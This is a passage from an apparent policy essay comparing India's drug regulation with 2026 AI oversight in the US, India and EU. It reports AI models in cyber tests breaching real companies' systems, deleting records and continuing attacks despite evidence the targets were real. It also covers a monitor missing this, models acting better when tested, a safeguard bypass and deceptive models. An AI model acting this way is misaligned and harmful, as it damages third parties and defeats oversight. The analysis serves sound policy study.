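The second premise depends on fixed costs taking a larger share of a small company's revenue. If testing a model costs $2 million regardless of how many customers it has, that is 0.02% of revenue for a company that earns $10 billion a year, but 20% for a start-up that earns $10 million. Vice President J. D. Vance said in February 2025 that onerous rules would unfairly benefit established companies. Trump argued in his December order that start-ups would struggle to follow 50 different state laws. In *Put capacity ahead of regulation for global competitiveness in AI*, Sujeet Kumar (2025) warned that regulatory barriers could put Indian start-ups at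 a disadvantage.

But a law can exempt small companies from its heaviest duties. California requires safety plans only from frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Smaller frontier developers have lighter duties, such as reporting serious incidents. Such exemptions can weaken oversight, though. India's 1979 drug price controls exempted small producers, which probably helped to fill the industry with factories that the state could not inspect. An AI law could reduce this risk by also basing duties on what a model can do, because a small company can release a dangerous one.

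Compliance may also cost less than start-ups fear. Subeer Sehgal of the Indian AI company Fractal expects testing and audits to raise costs moderately, partly because the government subsidises computing (Singal, 2026, *How India is trying to balance innovation and safety*). But Sehgal was talking about voluntary guidelines, and binding rules with penalties would probably cost more.

The third premise matters most in Washington, where the December order describes a race against "adversaries". India worries about depending on foreign technology. Singal points out that foreign companies control most of the models, cloud services and core software that Indian businesses use, and another government could restrict access to them.

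China's experience shows that binding rules do not by themselves keep a country out of the AI race. China had such rules on deepfakes, recommendation algorithms and generative AI while the United States had no general AI law. Yet in January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that matched OpenAI's o1 on some important tests, at a reported training cost of under $6 million. However, China's rules serve largely to control what AI can tell people, and safety rules might slow development more.

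Rules also usually apply to everyone who sells in a market, whether domestic or foreign. Mistral and its American competitors have the same duties when they sell in the EU, although Mistral probably depends more on European customers. Indian exporters likewise had to meet the FDA's standards and still became major suppliers to the United States, although some cheated. A lighter law doesn't guarantee independence either. In February 2024, a few months after France argued for leniency, Microsoft bought a minority stake in Mistral.

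The fourth premise is plausible because a country with no AI developers will struggle to find people who can test models. Rudra Chaudhuri wrote in *Disrupting AI Safety Institutes* (2024) that the Indian government did not necessarily have the skills to test AI systems. MeitY's committee hoped that voluntary measures would supply evidence for later laws. It also recommended letting companies report incidents without fear of penalties, which should bring in more reports.

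Under a voluntary scheme, companies choose what to report, and they have reasons to leave out their worst problems. India's drug regulator learned little from three decades of industry growth, since in 2003 officials were still unsure how many drug factories the country had. Expertise mostly moved from state laboratories to private companies. To learn from an industry, a state needs the legal right to inspect it and enough staff to understand what they find.

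MeitY also has the difficult job of both promoting the industry and regulating it. Rajagopalan describes it as more of an investment promoter than a regulator. India's drug regulators were in a similar position, and by Ray's account they kept standards low to encourage small producers. Some Indian companies did not want the state to gain expertise if it might lead to regulation. Chaudhuri found that people in industry feared a safety institute would become another bureaucracy.

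### Whether rules can come later

The history of India's generic drug industry tests the fifth premise. The first four justify delaying rules only if those rules eventually arrive and work.

A state almost always has the power to pass a law later. India used that power in February 2026, only three months after the guidelines, when it issued its first binding rules specific to AI, on deepfakes and similar content, according to CMS's *AI laws and regulation in India*. This supports the premise that rules can come later, but the argument also depends on the state acting before too much harm has happened, and then finding and punishing violations. Counting from 1986, India took about 39 years to give every drug factory a binding modern standard, and its inspectors and penalties still fall short. The United States did much better when it reviewed old medicines, so the premise holds for some governments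 and some problems.

India's guidelines give little reason to expect legislation soon. The committee listed new laws among its long-term steps, without a date, and did not define a mature industry or say who would decide that AI had become one. A mature industry also has more money and employees with which to resist regulation. In March 2024 MeitY gave way to a young industry within two weeks, though its notice was hard to defend.

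A company can correct an AI model on its own servers overnight, while correcting a drug factory can require new buildings or equipment. This is an argument for waiting to regulate AI, but it does not apply to open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. The American action plan encouraged companies to release such models because start-ups and researchers can use them freely. In 1937 the FDA's inspectors recovered almost all of the poisonous elixir by tracing the bottles. A later law could stop a company from releasing another dangerous open-weight model, but nobody could collect the copies already on people's computers.

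## 2026: Governments begin to restrain AI companies

In April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced Mythos, an AI model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. Anthropic gave it to a small group of partners for defensive work and did not release it to the public. The Trump administration, which had spent 2025 removing AI rules, then began work on an order about how the government should handle such models. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, traces the order to the April announcement.

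Officials in Washington therefore acted on what a model could do, before anyone had shown that it had harmed people. India tightened its drug rules only after Indian syrups had killed children in several countries.

### Models under test break into real companies

Evidence of harm emerged that summer. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on 30 July, and on 4 August Britain's AI Security Institute reported a case from its own tests of an Anthropic model.

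AI companies measure hacking ability by having a model try to steal hidden information from a fictional target. To find out the most the model can do, they switch off the safeguards that apply to ordinary users. In Anthropic's cases, an outside firm had built the exercises, and the instructions stated that the model had no internet access. A configuration mistake had left it connected, and the models broke into the computers of real organisations. One mistook a real company for a fictional target with a similar name, copied its users' data in bulk and deleted records. The British testers had deliberately connected their model to the internet, where it took unauthorised actions.

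Anthropic first described its cases as closer to operational failures, because the models' written reasoning kept referring to a simulation. By September it had changed its mind. Its researchers re-ran the most serious case with stronger hints that the systems were real, and the model usually kept attacking, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. They concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that favoured finishing the task and had been reckless about the harm. They also wrote that they should not have made strong claims about what a model believed based on what it wrote.

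Anthropic corrected itself publicly, which Ranbaxy did not do until prosecutors forced it to. But Anthropic's first account was too favorable to its own product, and a regulator relying on it would have misjudged the problem for weeks.

Anthropic was also slow to find all the incidents. Its first search covered about 141,000 test records and missed a fourth incident, which had happened in January. Staff found it in August because they were gathering records for an upcoming investigation by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million records and found no other case as serious.

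Anthropic's pre-release tests had given no warning of behaviour this severe. One of its newer monitors, which checks a model's reasoning for signs of trouble, would have missed the worst case because it concluded from the reasoning that nothing was real. FDA inspectors were similarly vulnerable when they relied on Ranbaxy's paperwork. This comparison is an inference, and Anthropic found no sign that its models tried to conceal anything.

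The models in these incidents stuck to the exercises they had been given, and properly isolating the test computers would have prevented Anthropic's four cases. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. Still, the public learned of the incidents only because the companies chose to report them. California's 2025 law requires developers to report serious incidents to the state, but Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI said voluntary reports had proved insufficient and called for mandatory reporting, with powers to investigate.

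### The June order

By July the US government had already acted. On 2 June Trump signed the order White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which works in three steps:

1. The government builds a secret benchmark that measures how well AI models can attack computers. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides how high a model must score to count as a "covered frontier model".
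2. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is building qualifies.
3. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", and may work with officials to choose those partners.

The word "may" matters because the order rules out any mandatory licence or permit for AI models. The order also sets up a clearinghouse in which the government and companies share newly found software flaws and co-ordinate repairs. A draft from May allowed 90 days of government access, and some people in industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm.

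NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* points out that the order rules out an "FDA for AI", an idea that had been circulating in Washington for weeks, yet creates the benchmark that a compulsory system would need. The benchmark improves on Biden's order, but it measures only hacking ability. A model that is dangerous in another way, such as one that could help someone make a biological weapon, might never count as covered.

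Trump could not have made the scheme compulsory on his own. According to Just Security, a law and policy site, a licensing requirement would need authorisation from an existing law or a new one passed by Congress, and courts would quickly block a president who tried to impose it without either. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the government found an existing law that let it go further.

### Nineteen days without two models

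On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same new model: Claude Fable 5, which had strong safeguards and was available to everyone, and Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards and was available only to trusted partners. Researchers at Amazon then reported that they had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify weaknesses in software and, in one case, to show how an attacker could exploit one.

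On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to both models, which required Anthropic to deny access to foreign nationals, including those living in the United States. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check a user's nationality on the spot, so it cut off everyone. On 26 June the Commerce Department let Mythos 5 return to "certain trusted partners", according to Fortune (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the controls on 30 June, and both models were available again the next day.

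In between, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. Government testers tried the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were extremely strong. The new filter also refuses harmless requests from programmers more often.

It is doubtful that Fable 5 was more dangerous than models already on the market. In Anthropic's tests, several weaker models could identify the same flaws, and every model tested could produce the same demonstration. The order did not cover one of these models, Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic had a commercial interest in this result, though anyone with access to the models could check it.

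The Commerce Department acted three days after the release, whereas the FDA waited two and a half years to block Ranbaxy's drugs after its inspectors had found serious faults. The Commerce Department's action was also broader. A factory under an FDA import alert can still sell its drugs in India, but the export order was in effect a product recall, which took the models away from Americans and foreigners alike because Anthropic runs them on servers it controls.

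But the government used a tool meant for controlling exports, and it had no published standard for when a flaw in a model's safeguards justifies withdrawing the model. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google have since begun to draft one. Their proposal scores a method of bypassing safeguards on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little skill it needs and how easily others could find it. The Amazon technique would probably have scored low on the first two. The companies have a stake in the thresholds, so a government body should set them, but even an industry draft would make the next intervention easier to predict.

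### Licensing without a licence

OpenAI was due to launch its GPT-5.6 models later that June. On the 26th it released them only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government, and said the government had requested this. According to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), the company did not think such a process should become the long-term default. The administration approved a general release on 8 July.

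Later that month, CNBC reported in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) that officials had started deciding which companies could have early access, a choice Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. A White House official told CNBC that the government does not approve private companies' releases.

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of Trump, argues that no single step amounted to licensing but that together they did, because every company had now seen what happened to Anthropic. He returned to the subject in October in *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), published by the legal site Lawfare. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank much friendlier to the technology industry, reached the same conclusion on the day OpenAI limited its launch. Its author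 had predicted this when Trump signed the order.

The evidence is limited to two episodes in a single month, and no company has yet refused the government and suffered for it. Anthropic had worked with officials for ten weeks on the approach behind the June order. That makes the episode more worrying for other companies, since co-operation did not protect Anthropic.

Conner is right about how companies now behave, but they still face something different from an ordinary licence. A drug maker that applies to the FDA can read the requirements, receives a decision and can challenge it in court. An AI developer cannot read the framework unless officials share it, and the June order states that it gives nobody a right that a court could enforce. The United States now has a severe sanction for AI companies without a published rule that they could break, whereas India for decades had binding rules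 for drug factories but rarely punished violations.

Such wide discretion invites favouritism. Since February the Defense Department has been fighting Anthropic in court over an attempt to label it a "supply chain risk", after a dispute about a military contract. Conner fears that a president could hold back one company's model while approving a rival's, or give one political party early access before an election. He has no proof that this has happened, and Lutnick lifted the controls within three weeks, which suggests that officials wanted the problem fixed more than they wanted revenge. Conner also concedes that another administration might have taken similar action against Mythos, so he objects more to the method than to the decision. Similar power over approvals helped to corrupt China's drug agency in the early 2000s.

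Others think the restrictions themselves go too far. RANE, a risk-analysis firm, warned that limits on releases could slow American innovation and help Chinese competitors sell their own models abroad. The delays so far have been short, at 12 days for GPT-5.6 and 19 days for Anthropic's models, but uncertainty about whether a launch will go ahead may hurt a company more than the wait. Axios' *AI+ Government* called the government's approach a "shadow AI policy", made case by case without clear rules.

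### A framework nobody outside can read

The government finished the voluntary framework at the end of July. On 4 August, officials went over it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others but would not publish it (Forlini, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, 2026). It was unclear who the trusted partners were or whether any foreign government could be one (Axios, *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026).

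The nonprofit Protect Democracy asked for the documents on 7 August and sued on 1 September, according to its *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026). It narrowed its request to the text of the framework, the terms on which companies join the clearinghouse, the identity of the trusted partners and the legal authority for these arrangements. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the two sides reached an agreement in September, but that the White House's cyber office refused on 30 October to release anything. The office withheld 30 records totalling 60 pages, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). The framework is seven pages long and dated 31 July.

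The government has a good reason to keep the benchmark secret. A published test of hacking skill could guide attackers, and developers could train a model to score just below the threshold. Those risks do not explain why the public cannot know which companies get early access or which law the scheme rests on. One reason officials gave for withholding the framework was an exemption that mainly protects the government's internal deliberations, which is odd because they had already discussed the document with the companies it concerns.

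Protect Democracy describes the framework as covering models whose makers do not release their code. If so, it excludes open-weight models, which nobody can recall once they are released. However, Axios reported that officials had discussed open-source models and that staff from the chip maker Nvidia took part in the meetings.

The government's testing unit is also publishing less. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, tests new models with the companies' agreement and used to publish some of its findings. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that in June officials told the center to stop publishing its reviews while they put the order into effect. An AI model is partly a credence good, since a business that buys one can rarely tell how it will behave under attack. Test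 results help such buyers only if they can read them. The FDA made a comparable mistake when it let banned factories keep shipping certain drugs and saw no need to publicise these exemptions.

### Old laws and new lawsuits

American authorities have also turned to laws that were not written for AI. In October the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, Axios reported. Anthropic said the investigation could be costly and could change how it designs its models.

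On 14 October eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, as Florida had in June. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions and in some cases assisted suicide, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI says it has built strong protections for young users and wants to work with the states on rules for the whole industry.

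These cases concern harm to ordinary users, which the June order does not address. They may also produce a public record, a judge's decision, and a penalty for a stated breach, all of which the rest of American policy lacks. But they will take time. The case against Ranbaxy took almost eight years from the first complaint to the guilty plea, and an AI company can release many models in that period. The FTC can also close an investigation with little explanation, while a state's lawsuit continues until the state settles or a court decides.

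### India watches Washington

India's rules of February 2026 require platforms to label deepfakes. The ministry issued them under the information technology law of 2000 without a vote in Parliament, so it could withdraw them as quickly as it dropped its notice of March 2024. Pattanaik finds that nearly all of India's AI rules apply to private companies and hardly any to government, although a state government's computer system wrongly cut off the Hyderabad widow's rice. However, the data protection law is now in operation, and a new AI safety institute has given officials technical skills they lacked two years ago.

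In a July interview, the IT secretary, S. Krishnan, gave a reason for considering a separate AI law after all, according to IANS's *India working on balanced AI regulatory framework with safeguards, innovation in focus* (2026). He said the United States had been the loudest opponent of regulation and was now regulating access to certain frontier models. American policy had been one of the best arguments for India to wait, since no government wants to burden its own companies if the market leader isn't doing the same. Krishnan added that designing a law would take some time.

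The same American measures gave India a reason to push ahead with its own models. When the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's two models, Indian customers lost access overnight and had no say in when they would get it back. Bharath Reddy discusses the effect on access to frontier models and on countries' AI sovereignty in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, an issue of the newsletter *Technopolitik*. American safety measures may therefore strengthen the case in Delhi both for regulation and for putting capability first, although this is an inference and no Indian official has said so publicly.

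On 8 October the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, promised a consultation paper on AI regulation within 30 days. According to Business Standard's *Govt to release draft AI regulation paper within 30 days* (2026), he said the paper would form the basis for regulations and that industry would have to carry out "a bulk" of them. In the same speech he announced a tender for another 10,000 subsidised GPUs and a guarantee that suppliers' chips would be used for up to five years.

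Vaishnaw also announced that the government will draw up a list of approved companies, and only those will be able to bid for AI projects from central and state departments. This could have more effect than the paper. China made generic drug makers retest their products by threatening their hospital sales, and India could similarly require safety tests for a place on its list without waiting for Parliament. Vaishnaw did not say what companies would have to show to get on it.

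By 23 October he was saying that AI's risks now warranted a law, according to EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026). This reversed the government's position of ten months earlier. The consultation paper was due in the "coming weeks". On 6 December, about a month after the original deadline, Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026) reported that it was still not out. The ministry cited developments in advanced AI as the reason for the delay, at a time of worldwide concern about AI and encryption.

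A month is very short compared with the delays in Indian drug regulation, and officials might reasonably want to take new evidence into account. The reason they gave is more troubling, because advanced AI will still be developing next month and next year. A ministry that waits for it to settle will never publish. Some parts of the paper, such as a duty to report serious incidents, do not depend on the newest models.

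An Indian government committee on AI and copyright finished its first working paper in December 2025 and said the second would follow in two months. In October 2026, members said the second paper had not been prepared, according to Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026).

### Europe's dates

The European Union is the only one of the three with a general AI law, so its debate in 2026 was mostly about timing. Under the AI Act's timetable, the European Commission gained the power to fine makers of general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, a year after those companies' duties began. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Unlike India and Washington, Europe therefore has a known penalty for breaking a published AI rule.

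Under the Act as passed, the duties for high-risk uses were due to take effect on the same day, though the Commission had proposed to postpone them. The Commission alone cannot change a date set in the Act, because the European Parliament and the member states must both agree to any amendment. This makes European rules slow to correct and hard to drop quietly.

### Companies let inspectors in

Some of the closest inspection of AI companies in 2026 came from private bodies the companies had invited. In October Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to an employee's, and compared the staff to the examiners that bank regulators station inside large banks. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. A separate agreement covers METR's investigation of the summer's incidents. It initially runs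 for eight weeks, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with the investigators.

In November OpenAI announced similar arrangements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential material and ask them to delay publication.

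This kind of access is deeper than most drug inspectors get. An FDA inspector who visits an Indian factory for a week sees the records that exist that week, while METR's staff can follow work as it happens. But METR is there because Anthropic agreed, whereas a bank examiner enters by law and the bank cannot end the arrangement. An evaluator that wants to keep its access also has some reason to be lenient, even if nobody asks it to be.

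The companies have sometimes restrained themselves too. In September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, after the model fell short in the company's alignment tests. These check whether a model does what its users and developers intend. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) mentions more deception and trouble keeping to authorised tasks. Shelving the model was expensive, and Ranbaxy's directors made the opposite decision when they learned that their company's data were false. But OpenAI set the standard and judged the results itself. In November it released GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI says did about as well as the older GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests.

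In its June post, Anthropic went beyond self-restraint and called for strong regulation that applies equally to every developer of frontier models, and for a durable and transparent process for government involvement in releases. The company had just lost 19 days of sales under a process that was neither durable nor transparent. It would also lose less from a rule that bound its rivals than from one that applied to it alone, though that self-interest doesn't make its argument wrong.

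### Who can undo each measure

The measures of 2026 differ in which of the four conditions they serve, and even more in how easily someone can reverse them.

| Measure | Condition it serves | Who can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| US framework for early government access | Inspection, if the developer agrees | The president, with a new order; a developer, by not taking part |
| Export controls on two Anthropic models | Penalty | The Commerce Secretary, who lifted them after 18 days |
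| Limited first release of GPT-5.6 | Inspection | The administration, which ended it after 12 days |
| FTC investigation | Penalty, if it finds a breach | The FTC |
| State lawsuits against OpenAI | Penalty, if the states win | The states, by settling, or the courts |
| India's deepfake labels | Rule | The IT ministry, without a vote |
| EU duties and fines for general-purpose models | Rule and penalty | The European Parliament and member states together |
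| Outside assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI | Inspection | The companies, once the agreements allow |
| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | Safer products | OpenAI |

The evidence is weakest for safer products, the condition that matters most to users. Anthropic rebuilt the worst of its summer incidents as a simulation and tested newer models in it. Claude Mythos 5 had taken a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two later models did so about 30% of the time. That is an improvement, but Anthropic measured it on its own models in a test it designed, and warned that the results may not carry over to the real world. No government has published a comparable figure for the industry.

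The fastest measures were also the easiest to reverse, because a single official could take them. The executive order is hardly more secure, since the next president can revoke it on the first day in office, as Trump did with Biden's. Conner wants Congress to pass a law that would let the president temporarily restrict a dangerous model if the government disclosed its reasons and the company could go to court. Congress might also be able to override the decision. He regards two bills introduced by August, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts at parts of this. Under such a law, the Commerce Department could still have pulled Fable 5 within days, but Anthropic could have challenged the order in court and its customers could have read the government's reasons.

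## Which lessons from drugs apply to AI

India's experience with medicines can guide AI policy only where the two industries share the features that slowed oversight. The table compares the industries on seven of these features at the end of 2026. No published study appears to make this full comparison, so the last column is inference.

| Feature | Indian generic drugs | AI | Catching up with AI is |
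|---|---|---|---|
| Outside buyer able to refuse | The FDA could block a factory's exports to the United States | The largest market is also home to the leading developers; India mostly buys | Harder in the United States, easier for importers that can test models |
| Agreed standard | Written factory rules and required chemical tests | No agreed test of a safe model | Harder |
| Number of firms | About 10,500 factories | A few frontier developers, but countless users of open-weight models | Easier for frontier developers, harder for open-weight models |
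| Undoing a release | A recall recovers part of a batch | Developers can switch off models on their own servers; nobody can collect downloaded copies | Easier for hosted models, impossible for open-weight ones |
| Tracing harm | A laboratory can find a poison, but weak tablets go unnoticed | Computer logs can reveal an attack, but unfair decisions go unnoticed | About as hard |
| Cost of a ban to the public | Patients ran short of medicines | Customers can still switch to a rival model | Easier for now |
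| Speed of change | Doctors have known the main poison since 1937 | The best models improve every few months | Harder |

### Who can refuse to buy

Indian factories that exported to the United States faced a regulator, the FDA, with no stake in their success. The FDA sometimes hesitated to punish them, mainly because American patients needed the drugs. India's state regulators also had local jobs and factories to protect.

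The United States is both the largest AI market and the home of the leading developers. Its officials promote the industry they would have to punish, which puts them closer to the position of an Indian state regulator than to the FDA's. They can still act against developers, as the Commerce Department did when it forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026, but they have a reason to be lenient that the FDA did not have with Ranbaxy.

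The European Union comes closer to the FDA's role. American developers sell there, and the European Commission can fine them under a published law. But its power is limited in the same way as an import alert, because a developer could keep a model out of Europe, or sell a strict version there and a looser one elsewhere, as Indian companies did with tablets. AI companies would save less this way than drug companies did, because a single trained model can serve every country. Still, offering two versions is easy, since Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were already two versions of one model.

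India is mainly a buyer of AI. Analysts in CNA's *Global calls to slow AI advancement are growing* (2026) think it should worry more about the consequences of wider adoption than about frontier development, which it is not yet advancing. The Hindustan Times opinion piece *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (2026) warns that if India waits, others will define AI safety for the developing world and India will end up with their definition.

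A buyer can refuse bad products only if it can tell them from good ones. China's hospitals could reject untested generics because a laboratory test existed. India's AI safety institute still had no working benchmarks in February 2026. Countries with fewer resources than India may end up relying on the exporter's regulator, as the Gambia did with cough syrup.

### A standard to inspect against

Tamil Nadu's inspectors recorded 39 critical and 325 major faults at the factory that made Coldrif, according to Laafon's *CDSCO Revised Schedule M* (2026). They could count the faults because each one broke a written rule. India's factory standard covers things an inspector can check, such as the water system, the condition of equipment and the approval of suppliers.

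AI inspectors have no comparable list. Brundage and colleagues want outside auditors to judge each frontier developer against its own safety policies, the law and the industry's best practice. A company's own policy is a weak standard, because a company that promises little can easily keep its promises. India's drug makers did not write Schedule M, although they won extra time to meet it.

Lawmakers also struggle to define which models a rule should cover. A California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Winter and Bullock point out that DeepSeek's cheap model made this threshold largely obsolete within months. Changing the threshold would have required a new law. Winter and Bullock would rather let a regulator define the covered models and update the definition.

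India's drug rules already have this flexibility, since the health ministry can amend Schedule M without a vote in Parliament. That makes the rules easier to improve but also easier to weaken. The ministry proposed a sensible correction for medicinal gases in November 2026, but in 2025 it used the same power to postpone the deadline for small factories.

Some models also detect when they are being tested and may behave better than usual, as a factory can when it has three months' notice of an inspection.

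Developers and governments could still agree on some basic rules now. Good manufacturing practice mostly governs how a factory works, because testing finished tablets misses too much. An AI standard could also start with how a developer works. A rule that someone must check that every computer used for hacking tests is isolated would probably have prevented Anthropic's four break-ins. An inspector could enforce that rule without understanding much about the model.

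### Few developers, many copies

A government could monitor the frontier AI developers with a small staff. Winter and Bullock estimate that the reporting rule President Biden's officials proposed would have required about five companies to each send the government one email every few months. METR now has six inspectors at Anthropic, and the same number at each of five developers would total 30. India needed about 3,200 drug inspectors in 2015 and had fewer than half that many.

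A frontier AI developer would also find it harder to dodge a penalty. At a meeting on 20 March 2026, India's national and state drug regulators discussed cases in which a state had cancelled a licence and then immediately issued another for the same premises, and others in which the same person had applied for a new licence, according to CDSCO's *Minutes of 68th Meeting (Hybrid Mode) of Drugs Consultative Committee (DCC)* (2026). An AI company that lost its right to operate could not restart so quickly, because a frontier model requires scarce chips and specialists.

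Open-weight models remove this advantage. Anyone who downloads one can try to strip out its safeguards, and no inspector knows where all the copies are. Chinese companies release many of the strongest open-weight models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports in its *Data Insights* that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023. Rules that bind only American developers may therefore delay the spread of a dangerous ability by months rather than years. The lag for a particular skill, such as hacking, could be shorter or longer than the average.

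Hosted AI models are easier to recall than drugs. In 1937 the FDA needed nearly all of its field staff to recover the poisonous elixir. Anthropic withdrew two of its models from every customer after a single government order, without having to find any copies.

That holds only while the developer keeps control of the model's weights, its trained parameters. Winter and Bullock warn that a developer gains little by delaying a dangerous model if a foreign government has already stolen it. They want the American government to write detailed security standards for AI companies and possibly make them a condition of federal contracts. Someone who steals a drug recipe still needs a factory, which inspectors can find, while someone who steals a model's weights needs only enough computers to run it. Delaying security rules is therefore a bad idea, even if other rules can come later.

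### Who caused the harm

Doctors can sometimes trace a poisoning to one batch of medicine. Laafon reports, for example, that batch SR-13 of Coldrif contained 48.6% diethylene glycol. Weak tablets rarely leave evidence that links harm to a particular batch.

AI can cause both kinds of harm. A break-in resembles a poisoning because the victim's computers and the developer's servers may both have recorded it. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026, recommends more reliable ways to identify which AI agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself) took an action. It also recommends that governments specify which records developers must keep. Together these measures would make an agent's actions traceable, much as a batch number makes a bottle of medicine traceable.

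A wrong decision about a loan or a benefit is more like a weak tablet. The applicant sees a refusal and cannot tell whether the software made a mistake. The fault may appear only when someone compares thousands of decisions, so an individual complaint may not reveal it.

Tracing the harm does not settle who should pay for it. Rajagopalan notes that no jurisdiction has resolved who is liable when an AI agent causes damage. The EU withdrew a proposed law on AI liability in October 2025, though its revised product liability rules treat AI systems as products. A committee of India's central bank recommended a simpler rule: the financial company that uses an AI system should be responsible for its decisions, however independently the system acts. India's 2020 rule on companies that market drugs rests on a similar idea, but such rules work only if officials enforce them.

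### What a ban costs everyone else

The FDA exempted some drugs from its import bans because hospitals could not get them elsewhere. When Anthropic had to withdraw Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its customers could switch to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, which was about as capable. On Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many tests into one scale, Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.7.

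Fable 5 had also been available for only three days, so few businesses could have depended on it. Dependence grows as companies adapt their software and staff to a product. The FDA let a similar dependence on Sun's plants build up before it tried to ban them. A regulator that expects to restrict a model should do so soon after release, when the restriction harms the fewest customers.

Fines interrupt supply less than bans do. Europe can fine developers a share of their turnover, which could punish a company while its customers keep using the model. A fine would not be enough if the model itself were dangerous.

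Governments can also depend on an AI developer. The US government wants to stay ahead of China, and India wants models of its own, so officials may regulate a developer leniently even when its customers could switch to a competitor within a day.

### Twenty-seven months of AI progress

India's health ministry published the revised Schedule M on 28 December 2023. At the end of March 2026, 27 months later, factories that did not meet it were still making medicines. The table lists the main dates, mostly from Laafon, with the leading AI model on each date and its Epoch AI score.

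| Date | India's factory rules | Leading AI model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 December 2023 | Ministry publishes the rules | GPT-4 | 126.2 |
| 28 June 2024 | Deadline for large companies | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130.0 |
| 28 December 2024 | First deadline for small companies | o1 | 142.7 |
| 7 November 2025 | CDSCO tells states to inspect small companies | GPT-5 Pro | 150.3 |
| 1 January 2026 | Rules bind every factory | GPT-5.2 Pro | 155.1 |
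| End of March 2026 | Some factories still do not comply | GPT-5.4 Pro | 158.6 |

The leading score on Epoch's index rose by 32.4 points while India was bringing its factories under one set of rules. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch set the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150, according to Globaia, a website that republishes the index. The rise was more than one and a half times the gap between those two models, which came out about 14 months apart.

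Progress also accelerated after the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, appeared in September 2024. The top score has since risen by about 14 points a year, while the best models of the older kind improved by only about 6. The top score continued to rise after March 2026, and Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* puts OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 166.

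The scores are estimates, and Epoch revises them as it adds tests. GPT-4's true score could be several points higher or lower, but within Epoch's ranges, GPT-4 and GPT-5.4 Pro are still at least 26 points apart. A more serious limit is that the scores don't measure danger or usefulness at work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models, including the two at the top of the index, on tasks from Epoch's own office. None met the standard that Epoch sets for its employees.

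The comparison is also unfair to India in that thousands of small factories needed new buildings, water systems and staff, while a few rich AI companies could change their procedures much faster. But the 27 months cover only the last part of India's delay, since officials had drafted the rules by 2018.

Slow enforcement hurts patients, but it does not make a drug rule obsolete. A method that detects diethylene glycol this year will still detect it in ten years. But an AI rule that refers to particular abilities or to the cost of training can go out of date before its first deadline. Europe has proposed delaying its duties for high-risk uses such as hiring by up to 16 months. At the recent pace, the index would rise by almost 19 points in that time, nearly the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

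Duties to keep records, report accidents and admit inspectors would age more slowly, because they do not depend on what a model can do.

### Radical optionality

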